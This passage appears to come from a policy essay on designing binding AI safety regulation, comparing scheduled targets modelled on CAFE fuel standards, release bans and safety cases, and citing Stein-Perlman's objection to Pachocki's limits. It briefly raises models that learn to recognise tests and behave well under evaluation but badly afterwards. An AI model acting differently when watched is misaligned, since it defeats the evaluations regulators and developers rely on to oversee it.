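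A binding AI safety target would work better if it tightened on a schedule. The law could require the failure rate to halve each year, or tie each step to how widely people use a model and what it can do. Tying the steps to capability would also let regulators avoid guessing how fast the technology will advance, as NHTSA had to when it set standards years ahead. But a schedule is only useful if scores are comparable from year to year. CAFE kept nearly the same test for fifty years, whereas AI developers have to replace their tests whenever models start to pass them all or learn to recognise them.

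Only a ban on release suits a danger that society can't accept even once. It would work best where tests can detect the dangerous ability directly, since the regulator could then require specific safeguards before approving the model. If the worry is that a model will behave well in tests and badly afterwards, the ban may never end, or may end for the wrong reason. Stein-Perlman makes this objection to Pachocki's limits, arguing that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. He adds that companies would keep improving their methods during the pause, so progress could be sudden when it ended. He would rather limit the computing power that companies use.

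A law could combine the designs according to how well each danger can be measured. Regulators might start with fixed minimums for known precautions, the design closest to the early CAFE standards, and raise them on a schedule as methods improve. For the worst dangers, they could require a safety case before a company trains, uses or sells a model. They could replace case-by-case judgment with a numerical standard once independent evaluators had shown, over several generations of models, that the measure predicted how models behave in real use.
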